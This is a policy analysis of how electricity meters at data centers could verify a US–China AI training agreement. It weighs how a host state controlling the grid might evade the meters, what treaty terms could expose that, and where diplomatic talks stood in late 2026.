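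### The role of power data in the proposals

The main proposals use power measurements for different purposes. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested that a country could monitor a rival's energy use from outside. This method is meant for finding hidden sites and needs no meter inside a data center.

Scher and Thiergart list power among several measurements that might distinguish training from inference, though they consider this speculative. They are more hopeful about restricting the network. Inspectors would arrange the chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still produce text for users but could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the wiring through cameras and inspections, without reading the code. The restriction may stop working if developers learn to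 train with less communication, and it would also hamper permitted services that send out images or video.

Baker and colleagues give power a clearer role. They describe six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to show compliance without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- analog sensors, including power meters
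- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

The power meter in the third layer checks the total amount of computing, while inspectors re-run samples of the declared work to check its content. Baker and colleagues expect that a host could probably get around the layers that use chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. One problem they list is predicting how much power a given job should draw. The A100 study that put β between 0.41 and 1.16, which Baker co-wrote, addresses part of that problem.

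The approach in the July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues depends on dedicated hardware inside data centers, which is a much larger undertaking than metering the power supply.

In their draft treaty of November 2025, Scher and colleagues mention power monitoring as one way to find chips, alongside supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. To check what the chips are doing, they would give inspectors ongoing physical access and develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves. A meter alone would not be enough, because their limit of 10²⁴ operations is so low that a large site's electricity reading could not show compliance.

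None of these proposals relies on power readings alone to show what a data center trained, and the experiments so far support that caution. A meter could be more useful under an agreement that limited each site's power or total computing, because inspectors would not have to establish what the electricity was for.

### Computing at other sites

A developer can train a model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers work together almost as one, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of a site that could contribute to a large run. At 1.4 kW each, 5,000 accelerators need 7 MW and could do at most 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Each site's meter would correctly show that the site had not done a run of 10²⁶ operations by itself, even if three such sites had done one together.

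Inspectors would therefore have to add up the readings from every declared site that could take part, including sites the developer rents in other countries. Rahman and Tajdari describe a similar problem in domestic regulation, where a developer could split a run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold at each. The combined ceiling is less informative than the ceiling for a single site. If a country's declared sites could do 10²⁸ operations in 90 days, inspectors would learn little about whether 1 percent of that went into a single run of 10²⁶ operations.

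Training spread over distant sites may also look different in a power reading. Kimpson and colleagues tested a program that looks for many chips working in step, and they excluded training methods that don't keep the chips synchronised. Slow connections between sites give developers a reason to use such methods even if they aren't trying to hide anything.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem because they have no meters. If a state hid the 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, those chips could perform between 7.8 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at peak speed. The higher figure exceeds the ceiling for the whole 100 MW site. More accurate meters at the declared sites would not reduce this uncertainty.

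Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips than look for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips. The draft treaty takes the same approach and forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At peak speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²².

Such tracking would show whether inspectors were metering all the computing that mattered. Suppose sales records showed that a country had bought 200,000 accelerators, but inspectors found only 150,000 at its declared sites. Even if every meter reading were genuine, the missing 50,000 accelerators could do up to 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

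## What can a state that controls the grid still do?

If inspectors own and seal the meter, the host state can no longer choose its reading. But a state that owns the grid still decides whether electricity reaches the meter and by which lines. It employs the utility's engineers, writes the metering law, runs or licenses the communications network and issues the inspectors' visas. It also keeps the grid records that inspectors might want to compare with their own readings. The table lists the closest precedent for each power and a treaty term that might limit it.

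| What the state controls | Closest precedent | Possible term | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | The Soviets powered the American equipment at Votkinsk | Backup power for the meter, fuel checks after outages | Whether someone caused the blackout |
| Switching | The Soviets would not move a railcar into CargoScan | Seals on switches that can bypass the meter | Lines nobody declared |
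| Planned outages | IAEA inspectors visit power reactors during refuelling | The host offers several dates, inspectors pick one | Outages at short notice |
| Utility staff | Operators may apply or remove an IAEA seal, but not both | The same rule for electricians | Staff acting on state orders |
| Metering law | Iran's 2020 law ended extra inspections | An exemption written into the treaty | A later law that cancels it |
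| Communications | Links from Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia failed in 2022 | Long storage, collection by hand | Why the link failed |
| Permission to service | Iran left requests for access unanswered in 2021 | Fixed intervals, spare meters on site | What to do if the host still refuses |
| Grid records | Inspectors at Karlsruhe copied the operator's charts | The utility hands over its logs before it sees the readings | Whether the utility falsified them |

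These terms would mostly help inspectors recognise an abuse. Hardly any of them would prevent one.

### Power cuts and switching

A grid operator can have good reasons to disconnect a customer, such as a storm, a fire or a power shortage in a heat wave. If it opened the breakers on both metered lines at the 100 MW site for three hours and fed the halls through an undeclared third line, the meter would correctly record zero for that time.

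Inspectors could then ask what kept the chips running. If it was the diesel generators, they burned about 75,000 litres, at the quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour used earlier, and the tanks should hold that much less. The agreement could require the operator to report fuel levels before and after every outage, and let inspectors install a sealed gauge in the tanks. If the host claimed that the halls had lost power, readings from the feeder meters might contradict it, and so might foreign customers whose service never stopped.

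Inspectors could also check some of the host's explanations without the utility's records. Alternating current has almost the same frequency everywhere on a connected grid, and the frequency jumps when a large power station or a city suddenly drops off. A small recorder plugged into any socket on that grid, such as one in an embassy, would register the jump. If the host blamed a collapse of the regional grid and the recorder registered no jump, the explanation would be hard to believe. A local fault is too small to detect this way. China runs several grids with separate frequencies, so the recorder there would have to be in the right region. No inspectorate is known to have tried this method.

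The meter also needs a battery. If the meter, recorder and seal electronics use 10 watts, ten days of operation takes 2.4 kWh, and a battery that size fits easily in a cabinet. Ninety days takes about 22 kWh, roughly a third of the capacity of an electric car's battery. When the line is dead, the equipment can switch to a low-power mode. The larger battery would matter if the host cut the meter's power but left the line live, which an agreement should treat as tampering.

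Switching is harder to supervise. Many substations have a bypass that lets crews work on a circuit breaker without cutting off the customer. Depending on the layout, the bypass may also carry current around the meter's transformers. Inspectors could use an electronic seal to keep the bypass switch open. The utility could break the seal in an emergency but would have to report it within a day, and any hours on the bypass would count as hours without a reading.

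An agreement could require the host to offer four possible weeks for planned maintenance and let the inspectorate choose one. Each line would still get its maintenance, but the host would have less control over when inspectors came to test the transformers.

The host also has reason to worry about control, because a foreign body would be attaching equipment to its grid. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification devices that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. A simpler solution for a meter is to give it no means of opening a breaker, which the host can confirm when it takes the spare units apart.

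### Approvals, service visits and repairs

It took almost 21 months to get all the equipment at Votkinsk working. If a new meter needed the same approval after every breakdown, a host could stop the readings by being slow.

Negotiators could have the host approve a meter model once, with a written list of permitted parts. Several identical meters would then be stored at the site under both sides' seals. When a meter failed, an inspector would install a spare, which the host could not hold at customs because it would already be in the country. For a new model, the host might have 30 days to object in writing with technical reasons, and silence would count as approval.

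Quick repairs also make failures easier to interpret. Suppose a country has 50 declared sites, each with a main and a check meter, and each meter fails on average once every five years. If repairs take 60 days, both meters at some site will be out at the same time about once every year and a half. If repairs take seven days, this will happen about once every 13 years. With fast repairs, a complete loss of metering at a site would be rare enough to investigate every time. These figures assume that the two meters fail independently, but a lightning strike could destroy both.

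Service visits would not need a large staff. Visiting every site every 90 days would mean about 200 visits a year. If each visit took two inspectors three days, the total would be 1,200 person-days, about 8 percent of the days the IAEA spent in the field in 2023. The inspectors would need visas valid for the whole year, and the host would have to accept a list of their names in advance. Otherwise, it could delay a repair by holding up visas.

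The maximum time between service visits should be much shorter than the time the meter can run unattended. Otherwise the host can use each request for a visit as leverage, as Iran did. If visits were due every 90 days and the meter could store a year of data, inspectors would have nine months to resolve a dispute over a missed visit before any data were lost.

None of this helps if the host refuses to cooperate. The inspectorate's main responses are then to report that it can no longer confirm compliance and, in an agreement between two rivals, to restrict the other side's inspectors in return.

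Benefits are another source of pressure, since a state might tolerate inspectors to get something it wanted. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy and that the body overseeing the ban on chemical weapons supports peaceful chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. American chips are the obvious benefit to offer, but their appeal to China may be fading. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, because it was building up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

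Domestic law can also block a service visit. Many countries require licensed technicians for work on high-voltage equipment and certified meters for billing. The billing rule shouldn't matter, because nobody would be billed from the inspectors' meter, and the treaty could say so. A data-security law that treated the power use of important sites as secret would be a bigger obstacle. Negotiators could ask each side to change such laws before the agreement took effect, though a legislature could later reverse the changes.

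### When a missing reading counts as a breach

Baker and colleagues note that a host's refusal to cooperate could be presumed to indicate a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could also make the refusal a procedural violation. For an electricity meter, presuming a substantive violation means concluding that the host probably ran a forbidden job while nobody was measuring. A procedural violation requires only that the host promised a continuous record and the record has a gap.

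A procedural rule seems better for gaps in the readings, because inspectors could apply it without guessing at motives. The host would be at fault if it had refused entry, cut the meter's supply or opened the bypass without reporting it, but not if the inspectorate's own meter had failed and the host had admitted a technician on time. The 48 hours suggested earlier for restoring the meter or admitting an inspector could start when the readings stopped. On arrival, the inspector would read the stored data, examine the seals, connect a portable meter and compare the running total with the last one received.

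Some gaps would have no clear cause, and the agreement could allow each site a few hours of these a year before they became a formal compliance question. The right number depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits energy, allowing 24 hours a year would hardly matter. In that time, a site with the 150 MW connection described earlier could use at most 1,200 MWh more than its declared 100 MW load would, or about 0.14 percent of its yearly total.

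The extra 50 MW could matter a great deal for a limit on training. It could run about 36,000 accelerators, which at peak speed would do about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations in a day, three times what Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow in a single run. Under that treaty, no gap long enough to be a useful allowance is safe, so an inspector would have to visit the chips themselves after every gap.

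Someone also has to decide that a breach has occurred. Scher and colleagues would give this kind of authority to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, while supporting each country's own efforts to verify the other. If the two disagreed about a gap, neither could outvote the other. Some of the council's responses could still be automatic. For example, a gap above the agreed length could trigger an inspection without a vote, so the two governments would argue about the findings rather than whether to inspect. Refusing that inspection would be a second and much clearer breach.

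### Could the utility keep consistent false records?

Some people will think this underrates the meter. A large data center's electricity use is hard to hide because it requires transformers, power lines, cooling and people. A utility that falsifies its accounts must also make them match a meter it can't alter.

How much this helps depends on how many other figures the utility can still change. Suppose a substation supplies 100 MW to the data center, 200 MW to a town and 95 MW to a steelworks, and loses 5 MW in its equipment, for a total of 400 MW. If the utility then runs a hidden line carrying another 10 MW to the data center, 410 MW enters the substation.

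| | True use (MW) | Utility's false account (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Data center, through the sealed meter | 100 | 100 |
| Data center, through the hidden line | 10 | – |
| Town | 200 | 205 |
| Steelworks | 95 | 100 |
| Losses | 5 | 5 |
| Total entering the substation | 410 | 410 |

The account's figures add up and match the inspectors' meter. To show that the account is false, the inspectors would need to know how much electricity the town or the steelworks actually used.

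The treaty could avoid this problem by requiring each declared site to have its own substation with no other customers, much as the INF Treaty gave Votkinsk a single main gate. All power entering the substation would then go to the data center or be lost on the way, so the utility could not attribute any of it to another customer. Many large sites already have their own substations. The state could still lay a secret cable from elsewhere on the grid, but that would take more work than adding a line at the existing substation.

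A larger hidden supply is harder to spread across other customers' records. To hide 300 MW, the utility would have to more than double the recorded use of the town and steelworks together, and anyone who compared the figures with the town's population would notice. The argument that power is hard to hide is therefore strong for hundreds of megawatts but weak for 10 MW, which is still enough to run about 7,100 accelerators.

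National statistics are too coarse to reveal amounts that small. Times Leader's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* reports a Harvard estimate that 403 of the largest American data centers used 82 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025, an average of about 23 MW each. The estimate had to rely partly on modelling, which outside experts considered reasonable because companies aren't open about their consumption. A hidden 10 MW load running all year would add about 0.1 percent to that total.

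The number of people who would have to know may be a better protection. A data center's own staff could run a hidden generator. A hidden grid supply is easier for a state that controls the grid to arrange, but it also needs line crews, control-room staff and whoever edits the records. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If 50 people knew and each had a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 39 percent. If severe punishment for leaks cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the overall chance would be about 5 percent.

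The meter's critics and defenders would probably agree that the state's control of the grid is less of a problem in a shutdown. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, says in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean turning data centers off and relying on inspectors, satellites and similar means. The tools would be needed to turn the sites back on. The state's control of the grid could even help in a shutdown, because the utility could open the breakers at the substation and inspectors could seal them open. Any power the chips used after that would have to come from a hidden or on-site source, and inspectors would not have to separate it from 100 MW of legitimate use.

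### How data centers differ from missile plants and enrichment plants

The two sides could hold a missile at Votkinsk while diplomats argued, and inspectors can reweigh a cylinder of uranium if they doubt the first result, but the electricity a data center uses cannot be held or measured again later.

An electricity meter also can't track what an agreement on AI would be about, which is the model a training run produces. That model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 2 terabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry it in about 27 minutes. A host could train a forbidden model and send it out of the building before the next service visit. An equivalent of the X-ray inspection at the Votkinsk gate would require reading the company's network traffic, which would be far more intrusive than an electricity meter.

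A training run can also move while it is under way. Engineers regularly save its state so they can restart after a fault, and they can restart at another site with suitable chips. If a host expected a visit to one data center, it could continue the run at another. The first site's meter would accurately record the drop in power, but inspectors would learn about the move only if they metered the second site too. Nuclear material can also be moved, but that requires a truck and a shielded container, and the host has to account for the material at both ends.

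The operator of a missile plant or reactor generally knows what the plant is making. Most data centers are commercial, and in some, several companies rent halls in one building. The operator pays for the electricity and keeps the cooling running, but it may not know what its tenants' chips are doing. Before declaring the site's workload, a host government would have to get the information from the tenants, some of which might be foreign.

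Private ownership of the data center could help inspectors, because a company that buys power from a state utility wants an accurate bill and so has its own reason to check the meter. If the company is really independent of the government, its records give inspectors a second source. Where the state owns both the utility and the data center, or can give orders to both, the extra records add little.

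It may also be unclear which state is the host. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules that further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. With such rentals, the data center would be in a different country from the one whose compliance was in question. A meter there would measure the site's electricity, but the country where it was installed might not have signed the agreement, and its utility would have no obligations to the inspectors.

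The United States and China, the two most likely parties, also supply their data centers differently. The news site Zerkalo.az reported in Russian that Trump wrote in October 2026 that new large data centers must generate their own electricity and give or sell any surplus to local people or the grid. If an American site generated 150 MW, used 100 and sold 50, a meter at the grid connection would show only the 50 MW leaving. To measure what the site used, inspectors would have to put meters on the generators and record power in both directions. China might satisfy the treaty with sealed meters on a few grid lines, while the United States had to admit inspectors to its power plants. Soviet officials at Votkinsk watched closely how the Americans treated the Soviet inspectors in Utah, and unequal access would cause similar arguments.

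However, inspectors benefit when one grid feeds many sites, because they could use the same meter, seals and procedures at every site and negotiate them only once with the utility. At Rokkasho the parties had to settle the equipment vessel by vessel. But a dispute with a single national utility could stop access to every site at once, so the agreement should let inspectors keep working at the other sites while one is in dispute.

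### The political position in early December 2026

The United States and China began formal talks about AI in 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that China announced the talks as an outcome of the presidents' May summit in Beijing, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. It lists access and verification among the concerns that could damage the talks. The first dialogue took place in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

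After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised one in November. Neither announcement, as quoted, mentions inspections or verification.

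On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge, and to set up the direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges need no instruments, because each side chooses what to tell the other.

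Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An electricity meter would not help, because a data center's power use doesn't show who approved a military strike.

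No separate November session of the dialogue appears to have been reported by early December, so the Shenzhen summit may have taken its place. There is no public sign that any government has offered or refused to accept inspectors' instruments at its AI data centers. The question does not seem to have come up in official talks.

Both governments' public positions leave some room for independent metering. Trump said on 20 November that the two countries could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). But he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which could easily include an inspectorate. He wants to keep American data centers at home, so the meters on American computing would mostly be on American soil. China objected to losing remote access to chips under the rules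 of 16 November, and it may be reluctant to give foreigners access to its substations.

The nearest existing arrangements come from chip sales. The American deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 attached strict security and reporting requirements to advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and a companion version went into the Senate's annual defense bill. If it became law, foreign data centers would contain devices required by Washington. But the buyers would accept them as a condition of sale and get no right to put anything in American data centers, so the arrangement is a poor model for two rivals who each want to check the other.

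At the UN climate talks in November, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary pledge for companies and countries to be more open about their data centers' power use. The pledge relies on figures that signatories disclose themselves.

Work on verification is further along outside government. In August, *Time* reported that a small group of engineers was developing technology that could make it possible to slow the AI race (Perrigo 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and discuss how the two countries could develop mechanisms both would trust. They also call for engaging public authorities and industry. For an electricity meter, that would have to include the utilities, because their engineers would need to allow the meter onto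 the network.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Proposing sealed meters would be a very large step from the talks so far, which have produced a reporting channel and a spoken understanding. The reporting channel could be useful if the two countries ever metered each other's data centers, because each would need a fast way to report a blackout, a broken seal or an emergency switch to the bypass before the other noticed that the readings had stopped.
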